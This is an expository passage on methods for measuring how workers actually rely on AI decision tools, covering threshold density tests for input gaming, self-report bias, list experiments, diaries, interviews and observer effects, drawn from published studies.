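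Repeat submissions are just as ambiguous. Screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reran their risk tool with slightly different data to understand how it calculated scores, according to research that the county's Department of Human Services cites. In a log, this could look the same as trying to get a particular score.

### Scores beside a threshold

When a score must pass a threshold to trigger a benefit or an investigation, input gaming can show up in the distribution of scores. Scores in a large population usually vary smoothly, so about as many cases should fall just below the threshold as just above it. If people alter inputs to move cases across the threshold, there will be unusually many scores just on the favoured side and unusually few just on the other.

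*Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (McCrary, 2008) turned this idea into a formal density test. The analyst counts the cases in narrow bands of scores, fits a smooth curve to the counts on each side of the threshold, and compares the heights of the two curves at the threshold. The test statistic is the difference between the logarithms of the two heights, divided by its standard error.

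As a simplified example, suppose families with scores below 50 qualify for help, and the distribution of scores would normally be flat near 50. There are 520 cases in the band just below 50 and 280 in the band just above. The difference in logarithms is ln(280/520), or −0.62, with a standard error of √(1/280 + 1/520), or about 0.07. The difference is more than eight standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If every extra case came from the neighbouring band, about 120 of the 800 crossed the threshold.

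*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) examines a poverty score used to allocate social benefits in Colombia, in a system that did not involve AI. Local officials calculated the score from household interviews. It ran from 0 for the poorest households to 100, and many programmes set their eligibility limit at 47. In the system's early years, the number of households changed smoothly around that score. After the government gave local officials the scoring formula in 1997, a sharp drop appeared at 47, with too many households at or just under the limit and too few above it.

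An innocent explanation is unlikely, because there is no reason for poverty to cluster at an administrative limit, let alone to start doing so when officials learn the formula. The drop was also larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians had something to gain from making voters eligible. Even so, researchers cannot tell from the distribution of scores which households had false answers or who supplied them.

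Many AI tools are less suited to the test. Allegheny County's software sets the default decision to "investigate" for most reports that score 18 or more, but the scores are whole numbers from 1 to 20. With so few values, an analyst needs the more precise probability behind each score to tell a sudden jump at 18 from a steep but natural change. The test is also useless if a tool has no threshold, and it can miss gaming that moves scores far past the threshold or moves similar numbers of cases in both directions.

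A pile-up can occur even when every changed entry is true. Suppose clerks make occasional typing errors in all cases but look for them only when an applicant narrowly fails to qualify. Their corrections are accurate, but they move some applicants across the threshold and leave those who qualified by mistake where they are. The density test would detect the jump, but checking the altered entries against the original documents would reveal nothing false. To discover the one-sided checking, the organisation would also have to re-enter cases that qualified without correction, which nobody had checked for mistakes.

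## Why self-reports of reliance on AI are unreliable

A survey takes only a few minutes of each operator's time, whereas planted cases and randomised trials require changes to the work. Surveys and interviews produce self-reports, which are people's accounts of their own behaviour. Suppose an insurer asks its clerks, "How often do you use the fraud tool's recommendation?" A clerk who handles 40 claims a day has to recall hundreds of glances, judge which of them affected her decisions, work out whether a glance counts as use, and decide whether it is safe to answer honestly. She can make a mistake at each step, and correcting one kind of error may not correct the others.

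### Faulty recall

Frequent, routine acts are hard to tell apart in memory, so the meta-analysis *Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital Media Use* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) treats self-reports as evidence of what people believe they do. It pooled 106 effect sizes from studies that had both self-reports and logs, mostly of phone use. Of these effect sizes, 66 compared the reported amount of use with the logged amount, for a total sample of 52,007.

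The correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.42), so the reports accounted for only about 14% of the variation in logged use. Group averages were also inaccurate. Of 49 average reports, only three came within 5% of the logged average, while 23 were too high and 23 too low. In the most extreme case, people reported an average of 73 minutes and the log recorded 4.

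Because self-reports can be too high or too low, researchers cannot correct them by scaling every answer down. Across the studies, people reported an average of 1.21 times the logged amount, but the confidence interval runs from 0.94 to 1.54, so the direction of the average error is uncertain. Some of the disagreement between reports and logs comes from the logs, which may count an app running in the background as active use.

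*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Use and Its Psychological Correlates via Months of Web-Browsing Data* (McKinley, Markowitz and colleagues, 2025) compared self-reported AI use with browsing logs. According to Dolan (2025), in *Most people rarely use AI, and dark personality traits predict who uses it more*, 499 students and 455 members of the public shared up to 90 days of browsing history. AI sites made up 1% of the students' visits and 0.44% of the public's. The public's reports of how often they used AI correlated only moderately with their browsing. However, the histories covered only Chrome and left out mobile apps, so someone who mostly used a chatbot on their phone could answer accurately and still appear to exaggerate.

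Self-reports may be more accurate about how much people use a tool than about how they use it. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared the survey answers of 24 people with 24 donated chat histories. The two groups had similar numbers of sessions on a typical day and similar session lengths, although the survey group reported about 2.5 more sessions a week. They differed much more in how they used ChatGPT. Paragraph-length prompts were 54 percentage points more common in the survey answers, and one-line prompts were 42 points more common in the histories. The histories also covered a median of four types of task, versus two in the survey.

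Voncken suggests that people easily forget short or technical exchanges when they answer a survey. That is plausible, but the study did not link anyone's answers to their own history, so the groups may have worked differently. The similar session counts could also hide large individual errors that cancel out. If the pattern holds for operators, their survey answers could be fairly accurate about how often they open a tool but unreliable about whether they skim, check or ignore its output. Asking about the last shift instead of a typical month should help, as should a diary that operators fill in soon after each case.

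### The wish to look good

People who remember their AI use accurately may still misreport it to make a better impression, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. In *Underreporting of AI Use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) looked for this bias among 338 students at the University of Chicago. About 60% said they used AI, but they put the figure for their peers at about 90%. In a podcast interview, Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas said that the largest group of the students reported using AI zero to one day a week, while the median answer for others was four to five days.

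The comparison works because every student is also another student's peer. Both questions should therefore estimate the same quantity, as a University of Chicago article on the study explains. Students risk less by describing other people's behaviour than by describing their own, so a lower figure for themselves suggests underreporting. In a separate survey, the researchers then asked 98 undergraduates to explain the gap. Many said that admitting to AI use would make a student look lazy or unable to do the work, and one mentioned fear of expulsion.

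Students could also be overestimating how much their peers use AI. They see ChatGPT on other people's laptops and hear about it constantly, but they don't notice the students who work without it. The Hechinger Report compares this to research on alcohol, which finds that students often overestimate how much their peers drink.

The wording may also explain part of the gap. As The Hechinger Report describes it, 90% of respondents believed that "the average student" uses AI. If 60% of students use it, the average student is arguably a user, and every respondent could correctly say so. A gap of 30 points or more could then arise even if all the students were honest and well informed. The wording cannot explain the gap in days per week, but overestimation could.

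Imas thinks the true figure is close to 90%, but acknowledges that the team had no record of what students did. The study is good evidence that the 60% figure is doubtful, but much weaker evidence for any other specific figure. Interviews with 19 computing students in *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) make concealment more plausible. Most of these students hid their AI use from classmates and instructors, for example by closing tabs or dimming the screen. Still, hiding a screen from a classmate is different from giving a false answer in an anonymous survey.

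### Concealment and exaggeration

Whether people understate or overstate their AI use depends on which answer could hurt them. In the podcast, Imas predicted that the gap between students' answers about themselves and about others would reverse in workplaces that encourage AI, because employees would overstate their own use.

Employees have reasons both to understate and to overstate their use of AI. Atlassian, a software company, asked nearly 1,000 US office workers to judge a hypothetical colleague. When the colleague disclosed using AI, participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend them for a prominent project, even though the work was identical. But in a Howdy.com survey described by HR Dive, 75% of workers said their employer expected them to use AI, and about one in six said they sometimes pretended to. HRZone describes online posts by employees who invented time savings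 to satisfy their managers.

The pressure to claim AI use may vary within an organisation. In a survey by Omni Calculator, 10% of respondents had told someone at work that they used AI for a task they had done themselves. The figure was 18% among team leads and 5% among staff who managed nobody. Team leads may feel they have to set an example, though the survey does not establish this.

Both kinds of misreporting can occur in the same workforce. In a survey of 2,037 working US adults by the software company WalkMe, 28.3% admitted to pretending to know about AI in a meeting, and 32.5% to passing off AI-generated work as their own (Fortune, 2026). Both figures were more than 16 points lower than in 2025. People may have become more honest with their colleagues, or less willing to admit dishonesty in a survey. All these surveys use self-reports to measure dishonesty, and most come from companies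 with something to sell, so their percentages are rough at best.

For the three behaviours that organisations most often miss, the likely errors depend on the workplace:

| Behaviour | If managers discourage relying on the tool | If managers require staff to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent non-use | Easy to admit, and some operators may exaggerate it | Risky to admit, so operators may say they considered outputs they ignored |
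| Informal check | Operators may exaggerate it to seem careful | Operators may hide it if managers see checking as wasted time |
| Input gaming | Risky to admit | Risky to admit, even if colleagues regard it as normal |

A survey finding that operators rarely skip the tool without telling anyone is least convincing where managers track its use, because admitting to non-use is riskier there. Anonymity and an outside researcher can reduce that risk, but they don't correct the answers of operators who do not want to admit something to themselves.

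### Limited insight into one's own judgement

An honest operator with a good memory may still not know whether an AI output influenced her. Suppose a radiologist sees an AI tool's mark on a scan and then finds the marked spot suspicious. She remembers both events but cannot observe what she would have concluded without the mark.

People can badly misjudge what influences their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by the stockings' quality. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had played a part when asked directly.

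People can also misjudge whether a tool helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

Both experiments show that sincerity and confidence are poor evidence that someone is right about what changed their judgement. They do not show how often operators are wrong about the influence of AI, because neither asked people whether an AI output had changed a professional judgement. Wording the question more carefully would not help, because operators lack the information to answer it. Researchers have to obtain that information by recording a first judgement before the operator sees the output, or by withholding the output in some cases.

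### Different meanings of "use"

Two people can give different answers about the same behaviour because they understand the question differently. For example, until October 2025 a US Census Bureau survey asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". In November the Bureau changed the wording to "in any of its business functions". The share of firms reporting AI use rose almost immediately from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The increase came from the new wording rather than sudden adoption, because the new question covered marketing, administration and other work that the old one had excluded.

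The same problem can make a self-report seem to contradict a log. Resultsense (2025) summarises interviews by Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, in which professionals described 65% of their AI use as augmentation (the AI helps with a task) and 35% as automation (the AI completes the task). In Anthropic's usage data, the shares were 47% and 49%. The two sets of data may have covered different people, but both descriptions could be reasonable even for one person. If she asks for a complete report and then rewrites half of it in another program, the chat log shows a fully automated task, while she remembers getting help with a draft.

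"Use" is especially ambiguous for a tool that gives advice. An insurance clerk who says she uses a fraud score might mean that she opens it, that she reads it, or that it sometimes changes her mind. The insurer could instead ask whether she opened the score on her most recent claim, whether she had already decided by then, and whether she changed her decision afterwards. Her answers may still be wrong, but the questions are clearer.

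### Reported use, trust and reliance

Operators can rely on a tool they don't trust, so the many surveys that ask about trust may mislead organisations that take the answers as a measure of reliance. For example, a clerk who distrusts a fraud score may follow it anyway because her supervisor has to sign off on any departure from it. She may also report using the score every day when she opens it only because the software requires her to.

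Raees and Papangelis separate perceived trust, which researchers measure with questionnaires, from demonstrated trust, which they infer from behaviour. They conclude that trust measures do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately, by following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. A trust rating is a single judgement about a tool, whereas appropriate reliance depends on what someone does in each case. Two clerks might both rate their trust at 6 out of 7, even if one follows the tool on routine claims, where it is accurate, and investigates unusual ones herself, while the other follows it on every claim, including those it gets wrong.

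Other evidence suggests that attitudes predict behaviour only weakly. At Urbanside, the American hospital, radiologists in the three departments had similar attitudes to AI but relied on it very differently. In the browsing study, people with more favourable views of AI were only somewhat more likely to visit AI sites. Parry and colleagues found that questionnaires about problematic media use correlated with logged use at just 0.25, compared with 0.38 for people's direct estimates of their use. The browsing and media studies did not measure trust in a tool that gives advice, so they are only indirect evidence. A trust questionnaire can help explain why operators avoid a tool, but an organisation should not use it to estimate how many do.

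### Indirect questions

Researchers can reduce social desirability bias by making it impossible to tell what any one person admitted. In a list experiment, they randomly divide respondents into two groups. The control group receives a list of harmless statements, and the treatment group receives the same list plus one sensitive statement, such as "I changed an entry last month to get a different recommendation." Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. If the control group averages 1.8 and the treatment group 2.1, the difference of 0.3 suggests that the sensitive statement is true of about 30% of respondents.

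Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used a list experiment with 1,386 Vietnamese undergraduates. The control group saw four statements on matters such as top marks and summer courses. A second group also saw a statement about having cheated with ChatGPT, and a third saw one about intending to. The control group then answered direct questions about past and intended cheating. According to *Research*, an article in the newsletter The Cheat Sheet that quotes the results, 9.6% admitted past cheating when asked directly, while the list experiment put the rate at 23.7%. For intended cheating, the results were almost the same, at 22.5% from direct questions and 21.6% from the list experiment. Students may have been less afraid to admit that they planned to cheat than that they already had.

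List experiments protect privacy but give less precise estimates, because the harmless statements add random variation. Suppose each group has 200 people and their counts have a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 30% then has a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 50%. A direct question to all 400 people would have a margin of error of less than 5 points, though its answers might be badly biased. A list experiment is therefore of little use in a department of 40. The harmless statements also need to be chosen carefully, because anyone who agrees with the whole list reveals their sensitive answer.

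Indirect questioning also can't correct a respondent's misunderstanding of what counts as misuse. Newton's *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* used a modified list experiment to estimate that 22% of the students surveyed had cheated in 2023/24. A much larger study, of more than 95,000 students at 20 universities, also asked indirectly and found that at least 9% of AI users had used it to cheat. Its lead researcher, Igor Chirikov, told Kapoor, a writer at UC Berkeley, that the numbers were conservative, partly because students had to recognise that their use was not allowed. Similarly, a caseworker who thinks of raising a rating as correcting it won't count it as gaming, however private the question is.

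Randomised response uses chance to disguise individual answers. For example, operators might privately roll a die before answering whether they altered an entry. Those who roll a 1 must say "yes", those who roll a 6 must say "no", and the rest answer truthfully. A manager who sees a "yes" cannot tell whether the die forced it, but the researcher knows how many forced answers to expect. If the true share is p, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/6 + (4/6)p. If 40% say "yes", the estimate of p is (0.40 − 0.167) / 0.667, or 35%.

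This depends on operators following the instructions. An operator who has never altered an entry may roll a 1 and still refuse to say "yes", which would make the estimate too low. Imas adds that such devices work less well when people are reluctant to admit something to themselves. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of the evidence on this bias, warns that methods for reducing it can confuse respondents or make a question seem more sensitive.

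### Correction for known error

If researchers know how often a question gives wrong answers, they can adjust the total without knowing which answers are wrong. They need two rates: the share of people with the behaviour who report it (s), and the share of people without it who report it anyway (f). If the true share is p, the reported share r combines the two groups:

r = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for the true share gives:

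p = (r − f) / (s − f)

Suppose 30% of operators report that they ignore a tool, but only half of those who ignore it say so, and 5% of the rest wrongly say they ignore it. The true share is (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.25 / 0.45, or about 56%. In a workforce of 1,000, about 556 operators ignore the tool and 278 of them say so. About 22 of the other 444 wrongly say they do, which brings the total to 300.

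The corrected share is sensitive to the error rates. If 60% of the operators who ignore the tool say so when asked, the corrected share falls to 45%, and if 40% do, it rises to 71%. At 25%, the formula gives 125%, which is impossible, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The correction also magnifies sampling error. If the 30% came from 200 operators, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 41% to 70%, even if the error rates are exactly right.

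To estimate the rates, researchers can compare some operators' answers with better evidence, such as a log that includes first judgements. The operators who agree to this may be unusually candid. If so, the comparison will overstate how often operators who rely on the AI say that they do, and the corrected share will be too low.

Error rates from one workplace may not apply to another. Suppose that 56% of operators in each of two departments at an insurer ignore the AI tool. In one department, about half of them admit it in a survey. In the other, where the manager has criticised people for ignoring the tool, only 30% of them do. If 5% of the operators who use the tool in each department wrongly say they ignore it, the survey will show 30% ignoring it in the first department and 19% in the second. The insurer might conclude that the criticism worked, unless it estimates the error rates separately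 for each department.

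## Diary studies and interviews

In a survey, operators have to sum up weeks of work in one answer. In a diary, they describe a single decision or shift soon afterwards, and in an interview they can spend an hour on one case. Diaries and interviews are still self-reports, so operators can forget or conceal things, but they have less to reconstruct than in a survey and more room to explain why they did something.

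### When operators write an entry

O'Connor and Ferguson (2008), in *Methods*, distinguish three diary schedules, in which participants write an entry after each event of a certain kind, whenever a random signal sounds, or at set intervals, such as the end of each day.

Event entries suit rare acts, such as changing an input to get a different recommendation. Suppose a clerk handles 40 insurance claims a day and changes an input in one claim out of 200. Over ten working days, she would need to write only about two entries. If an app instead prompted her at six random times a day to describe her latest claim, the 60 prompts would have a 26% chance of catching at least one changed claim.

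Random prompts suit frequent acts, such as informal checks. A clerk who checks half of the tool's outputs would have to write 20 event entries a day and would probably give up. With 60 answers to random prompts, researchers can estimate, to within about 13 percentage points, the share of claims she checks. *ILD collection methods* (Hamaker and Hoekstra, 2026) explains that researchers usually choose random times so that people cannot anticipate a prompt and adjust what they do.

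End-of-day entries take the least effort and leave room for explanations, but they are a poor way to count routine acts. *Using Wearable Sensors and Real Time Inference to Understand Human Recall* (Klasnja, Harrison and colleagues, 2008) compared 18 people's reports of sitting and walking with data from a sensor on their waist. In a single report at the end of the day, people underestimated their sitting time by an average of 170 minutes. With eight prompts a day, they underestimated it by 13 minutes per report, or about 100 minutes a day.

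Klasnja and colleagues recommend five to eight prompts a day at regular times. Twenty a day annoyed participants more than any other schedule. Participants preferred regular times mainly because each question covered the period since the last prompt, and they could not remember when a random one had come. A question about the latest claim avoids this problem. Checking an AI output, like sitting, is frequent and unremarkable, so a clerk asked at five o'clock to count her checks could also be far off.

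Researchers can combine the schedules. They might ask for an entry after every changed input, send a few prompts a day about the latest claim, and end each shift with one open question.

An entry should be short. In *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of people who use several AI models, participants logged each use for four days by answering six quick selection questions and three follow-up questions about their reasons. The researchers then discussed the entries with them in interviews. An entry for an AI-assisted decision might look like this one, from an invented clerk:

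| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When did you decide, and when did you write this? | 14:20 and 14:25 |
| What would you have done without the tool? | Paid the claim |
| What did the tool recommend? | Investigate |
| Did you check anything because of it? | Yes, phoned the plumber named on the invoice |
| Did you change an entry after seeing it? | Yes, cause of damage, from "unknown" to "burst pipe" |
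| What did you decide? | Paid the claim |
| Why? | The plumber confirmed that a pipe had burst |

The tool's log would contain the changed entry but not the phone call or the reason.

### Entries written after the fact

A diary loses its main advantage if people fill it in days later from memory. Stone and colleagues (2002) tested how often this happens, in an experiment that O'Connor and Ferguson summarise. Participants had to complete a diary at 10 am, 4 pm and 8 pm each day. One group used paper diaries with a hidden chip that recorded each time the diary was opened or closed, and the other used electronic diaries.

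*Patient compliance with paper and electronic diaries* (2003) reports on patients with chronic pain who kept paper or electronic diaries for 21 days. The paper group handed in cards for 90% of the assigned times, but chips in the binders showed that they had completed only 11% within 15 minutes of the assigned time. The electronic group completed 94% on time. On 32% of days, patients in the paper group never opened the binder, yet they handed in more than 90% of the cards for those days. According to the trade publication PharmaVoice, the paper group completed only 20% on time even with a 90-minute window.

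The experiment is strong evidence that people will fabricate diary entries, but weaker evidence that paper was the cause. Green and colleagues objected in 2006 that the groups also differed in motivation, in feedback on their diary completion, and in whether they knew anyone was monitoring them. In their own studies, paper and electronic diaries gave closely matching results. Several of the original researchers also had ties to Invivodata, a supplier of electronic diaries.

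A timestamp shows when an operator wrote an entry but not whether she left out an event. If the tool's log contains ten resubmissions and her diary mentions four, the researcher knows six are missing and can ask about them.

### A diary of students' AI use

In *AI Tool Use Among Osteopathic Medical Students* (2026), Brody, Schwindt and colleagues sent medical students a short form by text message every three days for three weeks. Of 1,332 students invited, 71 joined, and they completed 381 of 497 possible entries (77%). They reported an average of 186 minutes of study per entry, including 36 minutes with AI tools.

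About half of the variation in AI use was between students, and the rest was between entries by the same student. A one-off survey cannot capture variation within a student, although some of it may come from faulty recall. Each form covered the past 72 hours, though Brody and colleagues describe the diary as real-time. Students reported an average of 186 minutes of study per form, or about an hour a day. That seems low for medical students, so some may have reported only a single day.

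The form had questions about which AI tools students had used, for how long and for what purpose, but none about whether they had checked the answers or acted on them. The results therefore describe students' use of the tools but not their reliance on them. A researcher studying operators would need questions like those in the clerk's entry.

### Interviews about a single case

General questions about a tool tend to produce general answers. For *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025), researchers interviewed 12 designers for 90 minutes each about an AI tool at their company. They asked how the designers used the tool, how it had affected their work and how their view of its scores had changed, and avoided asking directly whether the designers trusted or relied on it.

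An interviewer can be more specific still by asking about one real decision. The critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s in research on experts such as fire commanders, takes the person through a single incident several times with different questions. Here is how it might work with the clerk's claim:

| Purpose | Question | Clerk's answer |
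|---|---|---|
| Choose an incident | "Can you tell me about a recent claim where you and the tool disagreed?" | She tells the story of the burst pipe without interruption |
| Build a timeline | "What had you decided when you opened the recommendation? What did you do next?" | She had decided to pay. She phoned the plumber, then changed the cause of damage |
| Find the reasons | "How did you know which entry to change?" | A colleague had told her that "unknown" nearly always leads to an investigation |
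| Ask what if | "What if the plumber had not answered?" | She would probably have entered "burst pipe" anyway, because the invoice mentioned a pipe |

In the diary, the change looks like an honest correction. The interview shows that clerks share advice on how to steer the tool, and that this clerk might have changed the entry without confirmation. Her last answer is weaker evidence than the others because it is a prediction rather than a memory.

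In interviews, operators tend to describe incidents they remember well, which are often unusual. To learn about ordinary work, the interviewer can ask an operator to open her three latest claims and describe how she handled each one.

Inattention is particularly hard to ask about. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) first told interviewees that people sometimes move on without fully considering whether an AI output is correct, then asked them to recall a time when they had done so. The explanation may make the behaviour easier to admit, but it may also suggest the answer.

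### Replaying the log

Operators remember better when they can look at their own log or a recording of their screen. Suppose the log for the burst-pipe claim shows that the clerk opened the recommendation at 14:13, changed the cause of damage at 14:14, received the new recommendation, "pay", at 14:15 and paid at 14:20. She had hardly any time to phone the plumber between opening the recommendation and making the change. The interviewer points to the five minutes before the payment and asks what was happening. The clerk remembers that she changed the entry first, to see what the tool would do, and then phoned the plumber to make sure.

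The clerk had misremembered the order, and the log alone would have shown an unexplained gap. But people can also invent a plausible story to fit what they see on a screen. The interviewer should therefore ask for the operator's account before showing the log, keep both versions, and ask neutral questions such as "What was happening here?"

Researchers also have to decide who chooses the cases to replay. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of AI companions, participants reviewed their own chat histories and shared screenshots of the parts they were willing to show. This protects privacy, but an operator who chooses her own cases can leave out the embarrassing ones. In a workplace, the researcher could draw cases at random, let the operator refuse any of them, and publish the number of refusals.

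### A radiology tool before, during and after its introduction

A single round of interviews cannot show how habits develop. In *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* (2026), Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues therefore followed a large public hospital in Brisbane as it introduced an AI tool that marks possible abnormalities on CT scans. They conducted 43 interviews of about 40 minutes each: 16 in the year before the tool arrived, nine during the eight-week rollout and 18 in the year afterwards. Twenty interviews were with registrars (doctors training to be radiologists), 16 with consultants and seven with radiographers, who take the scans. Only nine people took part more than once, so differences between the phases partly reflect differences between the people interviewed.

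Before the rollout, one registrar thought it would be "almost negligent not to look at" the AI tool. Afterwards, radiologists described different habits. One consultant looked for nodules first and then compared the findings with the tool's. Another used the tool as a checklist for complicated scans. One had usually written the report before looking at the tool's output and rarely changed the report afterwards. Another called the output clutter and usually ignored it.

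Some of them had also devised workarounds. One consultant used the tool's marks to find suspicious areas but interpreted them on the original scan, because the tool hid some details. Another waited a few hours to sign reports in case more AI results arrived. Others grouped their reports or changed the order of their tasks.

Interviews can help explain the delayed reports, which would look like slow work in the hospital's records. During the rollout, a colleague remarked that radiologists feel obliged to comment on anything that appears on the screen and fear legal trouble if they miss it, which suggests why someone might wait.

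The interviews don't show how many radiologists had each habit or how often they followed it. Naicker and colleagues acknowledge that people may have given answers that made them look good, although the interviewer had no authority over them and promised not to identify them to the department's leaders. Participants criticized the tool bluntly, which suggests they felt fairly free to speak. But admitting to ignoring a poor tool is easier than admitting to accepting its marks unchecked, and none of the radiologists quoted describes doing the latter.

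### Five English hospital sites

*Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues, 2026) is a study of five departments that introduced a tool for marking possible signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays. During a randomised trial, the tool also moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue on certain days. The researchers interviewed staff 34 times, 11 before the tool arrived and 23 afterwards, and some people took part twice.

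Radiographers tended to go along with the tool when it flagged an abnormality, even if they suspected a false alarm, because they were responsible for the final report. In a log, these decisions would look like trust in the tool, but the radiographers were trying to avoid blame. In Brisbane, uncertainty about liability had the opposite effect and made radiologists keep control of the decision themselves.

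Local conditions also affected what staff thought of the tool. One department had 13 radiographers who could report on X-rays and already offered same-day CT scans to patients with abnormal results. Its staff saw little for the tool to improve, but thought it might help departments with fewer people.

Stavropoulou and colleagues do not report how many radiographers described following an alarm they suspected was false. They also list the lack of observation as a limitation, so nobody watched a radiographer do this.

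Recruitment is another weakness. The trial's lead investigator at each site passed the invitation to staff involved in deploying the tool, and participants suggested others. The researchers also wanted to interview staff at two further sites that had decided not to use the tool after all, but their ethics approval covered only sites that had deployed it. The study therefore lacks the people who might have had the strongest reasons to reject the tool.

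### What operators leave out

Interviews can reveal behaviour that happens away from the tool, including behaviour the researcher did not know to look for. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026) drew on 20 interviews, eight shadowing sessions and 56 surveys about an AI copilot for counsellors. The researchers classified 80% of interviewees as users of alternative AI tools, but recorded no such use in the shadowing sessions or surveys. The gap may be partly due to the questions, since the survey figures count only what people mentioned unprompted.

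Operators rarely mention habits they no longer notice. A clerk who adds up every invoice in her head may not think of this as a check, and so may answer "no" when asked whether she checks the tool. Asking her to teach the interviewer the job, as if to a new colleague, can help because she then has to spell out steps she normally takes for granted.

Other acts are too risky for operators to admit. To encourage franker answers, *Co-Writing with AI* (2026) interviewed students who had permission to use AI in their coursework and tried to build rapport with them. Employers can similarly promise not to punish people for what they tell a researcher. But the promise may not cover input gaming that amounts to fraud, and a diary entry about it is a dated, written confession. Before the first entry, researchers should explain who can read the diary and what the researchers would have to report. In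 an interview, they can begin with the tool's faults, for example by asking when honest input produces a bad recommendation. An operator can then explain the problem before deciding whether to describe what she does about it.

Volunteers may also differ from their colleagues. Suppose 600 of an insurer's 1,000 clerks use an AI tool regularly. If 10% of these users and 4% of the other clerks agree to keep a diary, the sample will contain 60 regular users and 16 others, so regular users will make up 79% of the sample, compared with 60% of the workforce. In the medical students' diary study, only 5% of those invited joined, and 90% of those who did had already used AI for their studies. Managers who help with recruitment, as the designers' manager did, can introduce a similar bias by suggesting people who speak well of the tool.

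A researcher with access to the tool's log can instead invite similar numbers of frequent users, occasional users and non-users, and record how many in each group refuse. If most of the non-users refuse, the researcher at least knows that the study is missing their reasons for not using the tool.

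## How being observed changes the work

An operator may work differently when she knows that a researcher will read her diary or when an observer is sitting behind her. This effect, called reactivity, can lead a study to record habits that disappear when the study ends. A person in the room and a counter in the software can both cause reactivity, but in different ways.

An observer stays for a limited time and notices only visible acts. Operators who care what the observer thinks are likely to do more of what looks diligent, such as reading a recommendation aloud. They may put off anything that looks bad, such as changing an entry to get a different answer, until the observer leaves. An automatic counter runs all the time but records only one kind of event. Operators who think a manager looks at the total can raise it without changing how they decide, for instance by opening outputs they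 do not read.

How observation changes operators' work depends on what they think the observer wants. *Barriers to AI Adoption*, a field experiment on a large online labour platform, randomly varied whether human resources evaluators could see how much each worker relied on AI. Workers relied on it less when evaluators could see this, and because the visibility was assigned at random, it caused the drop. In a company that rewards AI use, the same visibility could increase reliance.

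### Hand rub and hospital auditors

The best measurements of reactivity come from hospitals, where auditors stand on wards and count how often staff clean their hands. In *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, Srigley and colleagues (2014) used an electronic system that tracked the auditors' locations and recorded every use of soap and hand rub in two hospital units for eight months.

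| Dispensers | Uses per dispenser per hour |
|---|---|
| In sight of an auditor | 3.75 |
| Out of sight of the auditors at the same time | 1.48 |
| The same dispensers in the previous week | 1.07 |
| One to five minutes before the auditors arrived | 1.50 |

Each comparison rules out a different explanation for the higher dispenser use around auditors. The same dispensers saw far less use a week earlier, so the auditors had not just chosen busy corridors. Use was lower elsewhere in the units at the same time, so they had not just come on a busy day. Use also rose only after they arrived. It did not change significantly inside patient rooms, and Medical Xpress' *Health-care worker hand hygiene rates increase three-fold when auditors visible* (2014) reports that the auditors rarely went in there.

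*Out of sight, out of mind*, by Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues, reports a similar effect on two transplant wards. In the room nearest the auditor, staff cleaned their hands 9.86 times an hour, compared with 3.98 when no auditor was present. The increase lasted no more than an hour after the auditor left.

These figures cannot be used to correct for the effect of observation in studies of AI tools, because cleaning one's hands takes seconds and everyone on the ward knows what the auditor wants to see. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, a task force's review, lists three conditions that influence the effect: many opportunities to observe the behaviour, low initial compliance, and ease of compliance. Opening an AI output that staff usually skip meets all three, so an observer should be wary of a high opening rate. Checking the output carefully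 takes more effort, and operators may not know whether the observer would approve of it. The dispensers also counted only how often staff used them, which is closer to counting clicks than to measuring reliance.

### Ways to reduce the effect

The FAA favours peer observers, but it offers no measurements showing that staff soon return to working normally in front of them. A colleague is less threatening than an inspector, but the operator has to keep working with that colleague afterwards. The FAA advises airlines with several fleets to have observers watch fleets other than their own, mainly so that the observers see the wider picture. A similar arrangement in an insurance office would mean that clerks aren't observed by the person at the next desk.

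Staying longer may also help. The Dutch intelligence officers eventually discussed in front of Waardenburg what they hid from their managers, which suggests they had grown used to her. But nobody had measured their behaviour before she came. The hand hygiene studies don't establish whether longer stays help either, since Vaisman and colleagues' auditors observed for only an hour at a time. The task force suggests both letting staff get used to observers and keeping observation periods short, but short visits give staff little time to forget that the observer is there.

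A researcher who expects the effect of being observed to fade can discard the early sessions. Suppose clerks change an entry after reading the tool's output in 1% of claims in the first session, 3% in the second and 6% in each of the next three. The observer might drop the first two sessions. The steady rate afterwards suggests that the effect has faded, but the clerks could also have settled into a routine for when she is there. The FAA's remark about staff easing back supports dropping early sessions in principle, but it doesn't specify how many.

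Concealing the research question keeps people from acting to confirm it, but they may still change their behavior because they are being watched. According to Medical Xpress, neither the staff nor the auditors in Srigley's study knew what the researchers were testing. Hand rub use rose anyway, because staff could see an auditor. A researcher studying an AI tool could tell clerks that the study is about how they handle claims, without mentioning that she is counting how often they ignore the tool's output. Some clerks might have refused to take part if they had known, so she should explain the full purpose afterwards and let them withdraw their data.

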